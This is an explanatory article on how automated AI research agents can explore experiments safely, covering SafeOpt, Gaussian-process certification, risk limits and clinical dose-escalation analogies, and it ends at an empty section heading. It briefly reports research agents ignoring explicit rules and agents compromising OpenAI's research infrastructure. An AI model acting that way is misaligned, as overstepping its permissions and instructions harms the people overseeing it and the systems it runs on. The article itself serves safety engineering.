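# How automated AI research agents should explore when experiments can cause harm

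## Why learning by trial is a problem when trials can do damage

A research agent is an AI system that chooses experiments, runs them and interprets the results with little human involvement. Safe exploration is the study of how such a system can learn about untried experiments without doing unacceptable damage. It draws on statistics, control engineering and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The subject matters more now that research agents operate real instruments and train real models, because a bad experiment can ruin equipment, expose private data or compromise a computer network.

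### Research agents in late 2026

In machine learning, an agent's experiments are mostly code. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with research ideas, writes and runs the code to test them, analyzes the data, writes the paper and then reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop with a 70 percent acceptance rate.

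The large AI developers use agents more as staff than as authors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. The agents also fail often. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October agents finished, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

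Agents do worse at open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the rejections may already be out of date. The agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek outside review and how long the paper could be, which is a smaller finding but more directly relevant to safety. Agents could ignore a harm limit in the same way if it exists only in their instructions.

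In laboratories the experiments are physical. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports on a visit for *Scientific American* to the A-Lab in Berkeley, where machines mix, bake and measure powders overnight with nobody in the room. An AI agent uses each round of results to propose the next round. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the line halts and a graduate student gets an alert. Other groups have expanded what the machines are allowed to do. In October 2026, *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues) presented a system that builds the robot skills and workflows it lacks. After researchers approved its plans, the system used these skills and workflows to make quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) in 96 reaction wells. A month later, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) described an agent that chooses which chemical samples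 to measure. It works within limits that people set for the whole campaign, and any operation that changes the state of the laboratory must be authorized first.

If the risk per experiment stays the same, a laboratory that runs experiments faster will have accidents more often. According to Sisson, the A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the pace of a human researcher. Suppose one experiment in a thousand does damage. Someone who runs one experiment a day will do damage about every three years, while a laboratory that runs a hundred a day will do damage about every ten days. Software agents have already caused damage. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which it runs training, and for two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment.

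### Two experiments with a limit

Two invented cases, one from each kind of laboratory, make the problem concrete.

In the first example, an agent runs a chemical reactor in which two liquids combine and give off heat. The agent controls the feed rate, which is how fast a pump adds one of the liquids. A higher feed rate makes more product per hour but also more heat, and above 90 °C the reaction can speed itself up until it produces heat faster than the cooling jacket can remove it. The agent aims to raise the feed rate as far as is safe, but it does not know where that limit is.

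In the second, an agent fine-tunes a language model, training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The goal is a model that helps with legitimate computer-security work instead of refusing, so the agent includes some risky examples, such as detailed answers about software flaws. With too many of these, the model may start helping attackers too. The company requires the model to score at least 90 out of 100 on a safety test. Unlike a model that is only stored on a disk, this one runs code and uses tools during training, so it can do damage before anyone has scored it.

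A *setting*, written x, is one possible experiment, described by the values the agent can choose. In the reactor case, x is a feed rate, such as 10 milliliters per minute. In the fine-tuning case, x is the share of risky examples, such as 2%. The *safety margin* g(x) is a measured quantity that is zero or more when the setting is safe and negative when it is not. If the reactor peaks at 78 °C at a feed rate of 10 milliliters per minute, the margin is 90 − 78 = 12 degrees. A peak of 93 °C would give a margin of −3 degrees. If the model scores 95 at a share of 2%, its margin is 5 points.

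The agent can learn the margin g(x) only by running x or by inferring it from other runs. If it knew every margin in advance, it would pick the most productive setting with a margin of zero or more and would not need to explore.

### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Any system that learns by trial has to choose between *exploiting*, which means repeating the setting that has worked best so far, and *exploring*, which means trying something less familiar that may turn out better. An agent that only exploits may stay at a feed rate of 10 when 13 would have been fine, while one that only explores never benefits from what it has learned. Statisticians call the simplest version of this choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must decide which to play next.

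*Regret*, the usual score for this trade-off, is the performance lost relative to a stated reference, such as the best safe setting. If the best safe feed rate yields 60 grams of product per hour, and the agent's first three one-hour runs yield 40, 50 and 57, its regret is 20 + 10 + 3 = 33 grams. With a good bandit method, the average regret per trial shrinks toward zero as the trials continue.

Good exploration can reduce the number of experiments needed. When Aspuru-Guzik's agent replayed archived measurements in a simulation, it reached the highest-yielding condition at about its seventh measurement, against an average of 14.5 for a random order. But the guarantees of the standard methods depend on trying every option, including harmful ones. One common rule uses the best setting found so far on most trials and picks a setting at random on, say, 10% of them. With 20 feed rates to choose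 from, each has a 0.5% chance of being picked at random on any trial. Over 1,000 trials, the chance that the rule never tries a particular rate is below 1%, so if one of the rates would rupture the vessel, the rule will almost certainly try it.

A more refined family of rules, based on optimism, gives each setting a score equal to its average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and runs the setting with the highest score. For results on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t counts all trials so far and n counts the trials of that setting. An untried setting has n = 0 and therefore an infinite bonus, so the rule runs every setting once before repeating any. After that, a setting's bonus rises whenever other settings are run instead. A setting with ten trials has a bonus of 0.96 when t is 100 and 1.36 when t is 10,000, so the rule always runs it again eventually.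 This is useful for slot machines, because a few unlucky early plays should not rule out a good machine forever.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most learning algorithms with formal regret guarantees "essentially rely on trying all possible behaviors". They also explain that these guarantees can hold despite a disaster because regret is averaged over many runs. If a ruptured reactor counts as a loss of 10,000 grams of product, and the agent goes on to make a million runs with replacement reactors, the accident adds only a hundredth of a gram to the average regret, so the agent still does very well by that measure.

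Agents built on language models can reach dangerous settings without exploring systematically. Unlike bandit algorithms, they tend to explore too little. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes fully autonomous research agents as having a "limited ideation radius" and as prone to short-sighted hill-climbing, in which each step goes to whatever nearby change improves the result. In the reactor, raising the feed rate increases both product per hour and temperature, so an agent that climbs toward more product also moves toward the temperature limit.

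### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Without some assumption that links settings to one another, no rule can find the good settings and skip the bad ones.

Picture two reactors that behave identically at every feed rate up to 10. At a feed rate of 15, the first runs at 85 °C and makes half as much product again. The second ruptures. An agent that has tried only rates up to 10 holds exactly the same records in both cases, so whatever rule it follows, it will try 15 with the same probability p in both. If p is zero, the agent never finds the improvement in the first reactor. If p is above zero, it destroys the second with probability p. A tiny p does not rescue it either. An agent that faces a hundred separate gambles of this kind, and takes each with a probability of 1%, has a 63% chance of taking at least one. In the words of Plaut and colleagues, "any untried action could lead to paradise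 or disaster", and an agent that learns only by trying has no way to predict which. (There are formal impossibility theorems along these lines for harm that cannot be undone.)

Whether it is safe to try a feed rate of 15 after testing only rates up to 10 depends entirely on an assumption about how tried settings relate to untried ones. A chemist would rightly call the example unrealistic, because temperature rises with feed rate in a fairly orderly way, and nobody expects a reactor to behave perfectly up to 10 and then do something arbitrary at 15. A language model trained on the chemistry literature can draw on the same assumption. The assumption only needs to be stated, so that others can check it. The only alternative is to get information from outside the trials, such as from a trusted person who already knows what happens at 15.

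### Reasoning from tried settings to untried ones

The simplest assumption of this kind is a speed limit on change. A *Lipschitz constant* L is an upper bound on how much a function can change per unit of distance between settings. Suppose an engineer works out from the heat balance that the reactor's peak temperature cannot change by more than 4 degrees for each extra milliliter per minute. Then L = 4, and one measurement at a setting x₀ gives a floor under the margin everywhere else:

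g(x) ≥ g(x₀) − L · |x − x₀|

If the margin is 12 degrees at a feed rate of 10, then at a feed rate of 12 it is at least 12 − 4 × 2 = 4 degrees. This lower bound reaches zero at a feed rate of 13, so the agent knows that 13 is safe without having run the reactor there, provided that L really is 4 or less. Plaut and colleagues apply a bound of the same form to how well a mentor's advice carries over from one situation to a similar one.

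The *certified set* consists of the settings that the agent can currently show to be safe from its data and assumptions. Here it includes every feed rate from 10 to 13, and it grows as the agent gathers evidence. If the agent now runs the reactor at 12 and sees a peak of 82 °C, the margin there is 8 degrees and the set extends to 12 + 8/4 = 14. In the fine-tuning case, with a margin of 5 points at a share of 2% and a bound of one point per percentage point, the agent could certify shares up to 7%. That bound is much harder to defend than the reactor's, because an engineer can calculate how fast a liquid heats up but there is no comparable equation for how a safety score responds to training data.

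A Lipschitz bound allows for the worst case at every step. The other common tool, the *Gaussian process*, is a statistical model that gives every untried setting a predicted value, called the mean, and an uncertainty, usually stated as a standard deviation. It uses a kernel, a function that sets how similar the values at two settings should be, based on the distance between them. Near a measurement, the prediction is close to the measured value and the uncertainty is small. As the distance increases, the prediction returns to its value before any data were collected, and the uncertainty grows.

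Suppose that before any data, the reactor model predicts a margin of 0 degrees at every feed rate, with a standard deviation of 10, so each rate is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Let the correlation between two rates a distance d apart be ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ is 5 milliliters per minute. After one exact measurement of 12 degrees at a rate of 10, the mean at distance d is 12ρ and the standard deviation is 10√(1 − ρ²). At a rate of 12, the mean is 11.1 and the standard deviation is 3.8. A *confidence interval* is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Two standard deviations either side of the mean give an interval of roughly 95%, which here runs from 3.4 to 18.8 degrees. All of it lies above zero, so the agent can add a rate of 12 to its certified set. At a rate of 15, the mean is 7.3, but the interval runs from −8.6 to 23.2. The agent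 should not try that rate yet, even though its best guess is that the rate is safe.

A result that is lower than predicted can still enlarge the certified set. After the first measurement, the model's mean at a rate of 13.5 is 9.4 degrees, and the bottom of its interval is −3.1. The agent then tests 12 and finds a margin of 8, lower than the model predicted. The mean at 13.5 falls to 4.5, but the uncertainty falls by more, so the bottom of the interval rises to 1.8 and the agent may now try 13.5.

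All of these numbers depend on the length scale. With ℓ at 5, the first measurement certifies feed rates up to about 12.8, close to the 13 that the Lipschitz bound allowed. Doubling ℓ to 10 moves the boundary to about 15.5 with no new experiments. Many of the formal guarantees also need a cap on the margin's RKHS norm, a measure of how rough it is. One measurement cannot determine the length scale or the cap, so somebody has to supply both at the start.

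## Defining the harm, the limit and a safe starting point

Before an agent runs an experiment, people have to decide what counts as harm, how much of it they will accept and which settings the agent may start from. The formal guarantees assume these decisions are correct, so if one is wrong, an agent can stay within its limit and still do damage.

### Measuring harm separately from performance

The simplest approach uses one number to measure both performance and safety. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the common version, in which a setting is safe if its performance stays above a threshold. This works when poor performance is itself the harm. For example, if an agent adjusts a medical treatment to maximize a patient's comfort, a very low score means the patient is suffering.

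A minimum output would not work as the safety limit in the reactor. Product per hour keeps rising as the temperature approaches 90 °C, so the limit would rule out slow, safe feed rates and allow dangerous ones. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) describes the same problem in robotics. An aggressive controller can score well by following its intended path closely on average, yet still overshoot and break the limits on its inputs. The paper therefore extends SafeOpt, an existing method for safe optimization, to use any number of safety margins that are separate from the objective.

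With several margins, a setting is safe only if all of them are zero or more. Room to spare on temperature cannot make up for too much pressure. The agent needs a measurement and a regularity assumption for each margin, and its starting settings must satisfy them all. If the confidence intervals for each of five margins have a 1% chance of being wrong somewhere, the chance that at least one set is wrong could be as high as 5%. To keep the total at 1%, the agent can allow only 0.2% for each margin, which widens the intervals and shrinks the certified set.

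### Four kinds of limit

In the formulas below, T is the number of experiments, xₜ is the setting in experiment t, α is a fraction that people accept and δ is a small probability that they accept. r(x) is the performance of setting x, and r₀ is the performance of the baseline, a known way of working that the agent can always return to. μₜ is the chance that experiment t causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened before.

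| Limit | Formula | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe experiment, with high probability | P(g(xₜ) ≥ 0 for every t up to T) ≥ 1 − δ | Damage to an expensive instrument |
| Cap on the share of unsafe experiments | (number of experiments with g(xₜ) < 0) / T ≤ α | Spoiled samples, crashed training runs |
| Cap on cumulative loss against a baseline | r(x₁) + … + r(xₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · t · r₀ for every t | A production line or website that has to keep earning |
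| Bound on the total chance of catastrophe | μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T ≥ 1 − δ | Explosions, leaks of private data |

Berkenkamp and colleagues use the limit that rules out unsafe experiments. The probability δ applies to the whole series of experiments, so with δ at 5%, up to one series in twenty may include an unsafe run. The formula does not limit the number of unsafe runs in such a series, so there could be one or fifty.

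A weaker requirement is to cap the share of runs that are unsafe. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, show that an agent can keep to a cap above zero without any assumption about how the safety margin varies. If the measurements are noisy, the agent cannot be sure which runs were unsafe, so it can keep to the cap only with a stated probability. The cap also does not reflect how bad each violation is. A 5% cap allows ten unsafe runs out of 200, whether the reactor runs one degree too hot or ruptures.

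The cap on cumulative loss comes from *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016). Its example is a hypothetical company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. In the reactor, the same limit lets the agent offset bad hours with earlier good ones. Suppose the baseline feed rate makes 40 grams an hour. After 20 hours at that rate, the agent has 800 grams and needs only 720. It can then run two one-hour experiments that produce nothing, because the minimum after 22 hours is 792 grams. A third failure would break the limit, because the minimum after 23 hours is 828 grams. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule that applies to each round separately. Under that rule, every hour must have an expected yield of at least 36 grams, however much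 the agent has already produced.

The bound on catastrophe treats repetition differently from the limit that rules out unsafe runs. Under that limit, the agent can use a feed rate with a positive safety margin a thousand times without using up any of δ. Under the catastrophe bound, even a familiar experiment may carry a small risk, which adds to the total each time the agent runs it.

Many reinforcement learning methods use a weaker limit than any of these. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms of constraint, and one of the most popular is a cap on the expected total cost. This limits the cost only on average, so a cap of 1 unit allows a 1% chance of losing 100 units. That is reasonable for an insurer covering thousands of reactors, whose losses average out, but it is a poor rule for a laboratory with only one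 reactor.

### How small risks add up

A laboratory that runs 100 experiments a day completes 200 in two days. If each experiment has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of completing all 200 without a disaster is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If each has a 0.01% chance, it is 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

The total chance of disaster over T experiments stays below δ if the chance in each one is below δ/T. For a total of 1% over 200 experiments, each may carry a risk of one in 20,000. At 100 experiments a day for a year, the same 1% total allows each a risk of about one in 3.7 million. This works because the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate different limits.

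*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same idea into the costs from which a robot learns. Over T + 1 steps, each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1), and each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1). If the expected total cost is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the chance of any unsafe step is also at most δ. The method is too cautious when unsafe steps come in clusters. For example, if a reactor has a 1% chance of overheating and staying too hot for 50 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, far above the 1% chance of any violation.

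A risk that falls over time can still be too high in total. For example, an agent might become more careful as it learns, so that its risk of catastrophe in experiment t is 1/(100 + t). The risk starts at about 1% and drops to 0.1% by the 900th experiment, but the chance of surviving all 900 is only 100/1000, or 10%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total chance of catastrophe to shrink toward the mentor's, whereas ordinary regret bounds control only the average per step.

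Experience cannot confirm that a risk is this small. Plaut and colleagues point out that people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not its probability. After 200 experiments without an accident, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 1.5% per experiment. Showing the same way that it is below one in 20,000 would take about 60,000 accident-free runs. The evidence has to come from engineering, often by combining safeguards that people can test separately. If one run in 200 overheats, and an independent relief valve fails one time in 100, then one run in 20,000 will rupture the vessel. Multiplying the two rates is not valid if the same fault can cause both the overheating and the valve failure.

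### Matching the limit to the harm

The choice of limit depends mostly on whether the laboratory can undo the harm. If it can repair the damage at a known price, it can treat the damage as a research expense and cap either the number of unsafe runs or the cumulative loss. A cap on cumulative loss is better when the damage varies in severity, because a count of unsafe runs would be the same for ten ruined filters as for ten ruined microscopes. For deaths, explosions and leaked data, no later success makes up for the loss, so only a bound on the total chance of such an event makes sense.

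The agent must also be able to measure the harm soon enough to act on it. A thermometer shows how close each run came to 90 °C, so the agent can learn from runs in which nothing went wrong. If the only signal is the accident itself, the agent can't tell how close a safe run came to one and needs information from elsewhere. A cumulative cap requires an up-to-date account of losses. If some losses appear a month later, the agent may rely on a surplus that it no longer has.

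One experiment can need more than one limit. In the fine-tuning case, the company can delete a stored model that scores 88 on the safety test and lose only some computing time, so a cap on the share of such runs is enough. But the model also runs code during training, and if it copies private data to an outside server, nobody can get the data back. That harm needs its own limit, even though it comes from the same setting.

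### Harms that nobody listed and harms that appear late

A guarantee covers only the margins that people wrote down. Suppose the two liquids in the reactor also release a gas when they mix quickly. An agent that monitors only temperature could certify a feed rate that bursts the vessel at 80 °C, even if its mathematics were correct. Likewise, a test of how a model answers dangerous questions does not measure what the model does to the network. When agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026, the harm came from what they did to the network.

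Two approaches depend less on a complete list. One is to rule out any action that would prevent the agent from returning to its initial safe state, whatever the reason, as an algorithm by Wachi and colleagues does. The algorithm still needs a model good enough to predict when the agent could return. The other approach is to copy a mentor with broader judgment. The agent that Plaut and colleagues study is never given a measure of harm, only what the mentor would do, so their guarantees apply to every measure of harm for which advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. If the mentor has not thought of the gas either, the agent will repeat the mentor's mistake.

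Late harms are a familiar problem in trials of cancer drugs, where doctors usually decide whether to raise the dose from what happens in the first treatment cycle, which generally lasts four weeks. Welsh, Spicer and Sarker (2018), in *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials*, reviewed the records of 127 patients at a London hospital. Of 17 events that counted as dose-limiting, 7 came after the first cycle. The numbers are small, but drugs that act on the immune system show the same pattern more clearly. According to *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents*, a pooled analysis of 576 patients on the drug nivolumab found that skin side effects took a median of 5 weeks to appear and kidney side effects about 15.

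Delayed harm is a bigger problem when a research agent works quickly. If a harm takes 28 days to appear and the laboratory runs 100 experiments a day, it will run 2,800 experiments before the first harm appears. The safest response is to wait at each new level of risk until the full observation period has passed. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 722 papers on trial design and describes a faster option, which gives partial weight to patients who are still being observed. For example, a patient who has been well for half the period might count as half a patient. This is reasonable if the harm is about equally likely at any time, but if it occurs only near the end, staying well for the first half is almost no evidence of safety.

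### Where the first safe settings come from

The methods that start from certified settings need an initial set of them, though Zhang and colleagues note that one setting can be enough. These settings do not have to perform well. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that in robotics, people can often get safe but poor initial values from a simulation or from knowledge of the field.

Existing practice is usually the best source of a safe starting point. If a factory has run its reactor at a feed rate of 10 for five years, the agent has good evidence that it can start there. But that evidence applies only while conditions stay the same. A dirtier cooling jacket or a more concentrated liquid can make the old feed rate unsafe.

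When there is no existing practice, people can use a simulation to choose a starting point, as long as they check what happens if the simulation is wrong. Suppose the cooling jacket is at 40 °C, and a simulation predicts a peak of 61 °C at a feed rate of 6 and 75 °C at a rate of 10. Both look safe. If the real cooling is a third weaker than simulated, the temperature rise above the jacket will be 50% larger, and the peaks will be about 72 °C and 93 °C. Only the feed rate of 6 is still safe with that error, so the agent should start there.

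Small-scale trials replace some of these assumptions with measurements, and an accident in a flask does less damage than one in a factory. But scale can change the result. A vessel of the same shape but ten times as wide holds a thousand times as much liquid with only a hundred times as much surface, so each liter has a tenth of the cooling surface. A reaction that stays cool in a flask may therefore overheat in a tank. Similarly, a small language model may be harmless because it is not capable enough to do damage with what it has learned, in which case a good result is weak evidence that a larger one is safe. It is safer to increase the scale in several steps and measure the margin again at each.

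Drug developers face a similar problem when they go from animals to people. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which doctors started at 1% of the highest dose that dogs could tolerate. The dose they finally chose for people was 560 times the starting dose. Such a cautious start meant that the first patients received doses far too low to be likely to help them.

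The opposite error was much worse. On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. Within minutes they began to have a severe immune reaction, and some were permanently injured. The developers had based the starting dose on a fraction of the amount that seemed harmless in animals, a method that *TGN1412* says "proved dangerously wrong" in this case. According to *Living in LALA land?*, scientists already knew that molecules of this type could trigger the release of inflammatory substances. The developers knew of this danger and tested for it in monkeys, which showed only a slight release, but a difference between monkey and human cells may have hidden how strong the effect would be in people.

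### Dose escalation as a worked procedure

In early clinical trials, researchers have long had to explore with experiments that can hurt people. They usually aim to find the maximum tolerated dose, at which an acceptable share of patients suffers a severe side effect. In cancer trials that share is often between 20% and 35%, which would be intolerable in most other fields, but the patients are seriously ill and too low a dose does not treat them effectively. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* therefore aims both to raise the dose quickly and to limit the number of severe side effects.

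The most common procedure is the *3+3 rule*. Three patients receive the lowest dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three receive the next dose up. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a severe side effect. Once two patients at any dose have severe side effects, the trial stops and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

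The rule is easy to follow, but it learns very little from each group. If p is the true chance of a severe side effect at a dose, the chance that the trial moves up is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² · (1 − p)³

For a dose that severely harms half of all patients, this comes to 17%. For one that severely harms a fifth, which would be acceptable in many cancer trials, the rule stops 29% of the time. Wheeler and colleagues say the rule has poor accuracy because it uses only the results at the current dose and doesn't require anyone to state what level of harm is acceptable.

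The *continual reassessment method* uses a statistical model instead, and it works as follows:

1. Doctors choose the acceptable chance of a severe side effect, such as 33%.
2. They guess the chance at each dose before the trial begins.
3. Statisticians fit a curve through these guesses, with one or two adjustable numbers, on the assumption that risk rises with dose.
4. After each group of one to three patients, they update the curve with all the results so far.
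5. The next group receives the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the acceptable level.
6. The trial ends when it reaches its planned size or when more patients are unlikely to change the answer. It also ends if even the lowest dose is probably too harmful.

Suppose the guesses for five doses are 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50%. One common curve raises each guess to the same power a, which starts at 1. If patients have more side effects than expected, the estimate of a might fall to 0.7. The five risks then become 12%, 20%, 27%, 46% and 62%, and the third dose is now closest to 33% instead of the fourth. Because the curve's shape is assumed, one group's results change the estimates for every dose, including doses that nobody has received, much as a kernel allows in a Gaussian process.

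It can also make the method overconfident. Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukemia trial that used those same five guesses with a different curve. The first three patients received 0.5 milligrams per square meter of body surface per day and had no severe side effects. The model then selected the highest dose, 6 milligrams, for the next group. The investigators overrode the model and gave 3 milligrams. By the end of the trial, the model estimated a 53% chance of a severe side effect at 6 milligrams.

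Trials now often add rules that override the model. Many start below the dose doctors expect to be right, do not skip untested doses, and do not raise the dose immediately after a patient is harmed. Regulators may also require a trial to observe the first patient at a new dose before treating others. An automated laboratory that fills 96 wells at once could follow the same rule by running a new reaction in one well first.

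Even with no skipping allowed, the method's results depend on the initial guesses. *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2021) simulated 1,000 trials for each of eight relationships between dose and harm, using six sets of guesses. On average, the method found the right dose in 54% to 64% of trials, depending on the guesses, compared with 50% for the 3+3 rule. But it chose too high a dose in 14% to 31% of trials, compared with 5% for the 3+3 rule. For one drug, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 72%, compared with 65% for the 3+3 rule. The method's advantage in accuracy may disappear when there are only three doses to choose from. The two methods were about equally accurate in simulations by Hinsley (2019), reported in *Selected Abstracts from the 2019 NCRI Cancer Conference*.

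Doctors still use simple rules to design trials, although statisticians have mostly moved on from them. Such rules account for less than 10% of the new designs that Riviere and colleagues found. Yet Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, found that about 74% of the cancer trials they reviewed from 2020 to 2022 used the 3+3 rule. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suggest that it may remain in use only because it is easy to explain.

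A research agent has some advantages over a doctor. A reactor varies less from run to run than patients do from one another. A temperature reading also shows how close a run came to the limit, while most trial designs record only whether a severe side effect occurred. But the leukemia trial avoided the jump to 6 milligrams because people reviewed the model's choice before anyone received the drug, and an agent that works overnight has no such review unless someone builds it in. Part of the review can be done in advance. Wheeler and colleagues recommend working out every sequence of doses that could follow from the next few groups' results, so that the team can find unacceptable jumps and change the design. A laboratory could similarly give its agent invented results and check which experiment it would run next.

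## Certifying untried experiments and choosing the next one

Once people have set a limit and a starting set, the agent decides before each run which untried settings it can show to be safe and which safe setting to run next. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which makes both decisions and is the basis for much later work. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, in which an agent uses a statistical model of past results to pick the next experiment. Ordinary Bayesian optimization may pick any setting, but SafeOpt picks only from those it has shown to be safe. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), the main attraction of Bayesian optimization is that it needs little data, which matters when each experiment is expensive.

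### How SafeOpt works

The agent starts with a finite list of settings, a starting set, a Lipschitz constant L and a Gaussian process model. The version below follows Berkenkamp and colleagues in modeling performance and each safety margin separately. Before every experiment, the agent does the following:

1. It computes a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) on the safety margin at every setting x, and another pair of bounds on performance. Each bound is the model's mean minus or plus a multiple of its standard deviation.
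2. It certifies a setting x′ if some setting x that is already in the certified set satisfies ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ 0.
3. It lists the *potential maximizers*. These are the certified settings whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound on performance in the certified set. Every other certified setting is already known to be worse than an available alternative.
4. It lists the *potential expanders*. These are the certified settings x for which u(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ 0 for at least one uncertified setting x′. If the margin at x turned out to be as high as its upper bound, the certified set would grow.
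5. It runs the potential maximizer or potential expander with the widest gap between its bounds, then updates the model with the result.

The agent can stop when the widest of these gaps falls below a chosen accuracy. It then recommends the certified setting with the highest lower bound on performance.

The agent uses the upper bounds only to choose which certified setting to run. A high upper bound can lead it to run a setting at the edge of the certified set, but only the lower bounds determine where that edge is.

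SafeOpt also keeps the old bound whenever a new result would loosen it, so the certified set can grow but not shrink. This makes the mathematics easier, but a setting certified by mistake stays certified. Berkenkamp and colleagues' more practical version drops this rule and recomputes the certified set from the current model each time.

### A worked example with the reactor

Suppose a larger version of the reactor has the same limit of 90 °C, with its feed rate measured in liters per minute. Engineers put L at 10 degrees for each liter per minute, and the agent may start at a feed rate of 1.0. The highest safe feed rate is about 6.2, but the agent does not know this. After running a feed rate, the agent knows the margin there to within 2 degrees. It always runs the highest rate it has certified.

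| Feed rate run | Estimated margin | Lower bound | Lower bound ÷ L | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32 °C | 30 °C | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 4.0 | 12 °C | 10 °C | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 5.0 | 7 °C | 5 °C | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 5.5 | 4 °C | 2 °C | 0.2 | 5.7 |

The steps shrink because the length of each one is the lower bound divided by L, and the margin falls toward zero as the feed rate approaches the limit. If the margin fell by 10 degrees per liter and the measurements were perfect, a single step would reach the limit exactly. Here the margin falls by only about 6 degrees per liter, so even with perfect measurements each step would cover about 60% of the remaining distance, and the agent would keep approaching the limit without reaching it.

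Measurement error stops the agent sooner. The lower bound is 2 degrees below the estimate, so it reaches zero while the true margin is still about 2 degrees, at a feed rate of about 5.85. To go further, the agent has to repeat runs near the edge until the interval narrows. Halving the uncertainty to 1 degree would mean it could reach a feed rate of about 6.0. But random error falls with the square root of the number of measurements, so halving it takes about four times as many runs.

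The agent does not always run the highest certified feed rate. Suppose it has just tested 4.0, has certified everything up to 5.0, and is considering rates in steps of 0.1. The table shows five of these rates.

| Feed rate | Product, kg per hour | Margin, °C | Potential maximizer | Potential expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 to 12 | 30 to 34 | No | No |
| 3.0 | 27 to 33 | 16 to 22 | No | Yes, up to 5.2 |
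| 4.0 | 38 to 40 | 10 to 14 | No | Yes, up to 5.4 |
| 4.5 | 40 to 46 | 4 to 15 | Yes | Yes, up to 6.0 |
| 5.0 | 41 to 53 | 0 to 14 | Yes | Yes, up to 6.4 |

The highest lower bound on product is 41 kilograms, at a feed rate of 5.0. A rate of 4.0 makes at most 40 kilograms, so it cannot be the best. It could still expand the certified set, because a margin of 14 degrees there would certify rates up to 5.4. A rate of 1.0 can neither be the best nor expand the set, so the agent has no reason to run it again. The intervals at 5.0 are the widest for both product and margin, so the agent runs 5.0 next.

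One entry shows why the agent needs lower bounds to certify settings. The upper bound at 5.0 suggests that feed rates up to 6.4 might be safe, but the true limit is 6.2. An agent that relied on upper bounds could overheat the reactor on its next run.

### Why the agent must test poor settings

A simpler rule would keep the same certified set and always run the setting in it with the highest upper bound on performance. Sui and colleagues compared this rule with SafeOpt on 100 randomly generated functions, with 100 starting points for each and 100 experiments from each starting point. SafeOpt had lower regret on average. The simpler rule sometimes failed to reach better settings beyond the certified set because it never tested the poorly performing settings at the set's edge. This could happen in the reactor if output dipped between feed rates of 5.0 and 5.4 and then rose again.

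They also tested the methods on a public set of movie ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. One user's starting set contained only *Return of the Jedi*, which that user had rated 5 out of 5. The fourth movie recommended by an optimistic method with no safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. SafeOpt's first four recommendations were *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all rated above the threshold. SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe recommendations, and it reached slightly more movies than the simpler rule.

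### What the theorem guarantees

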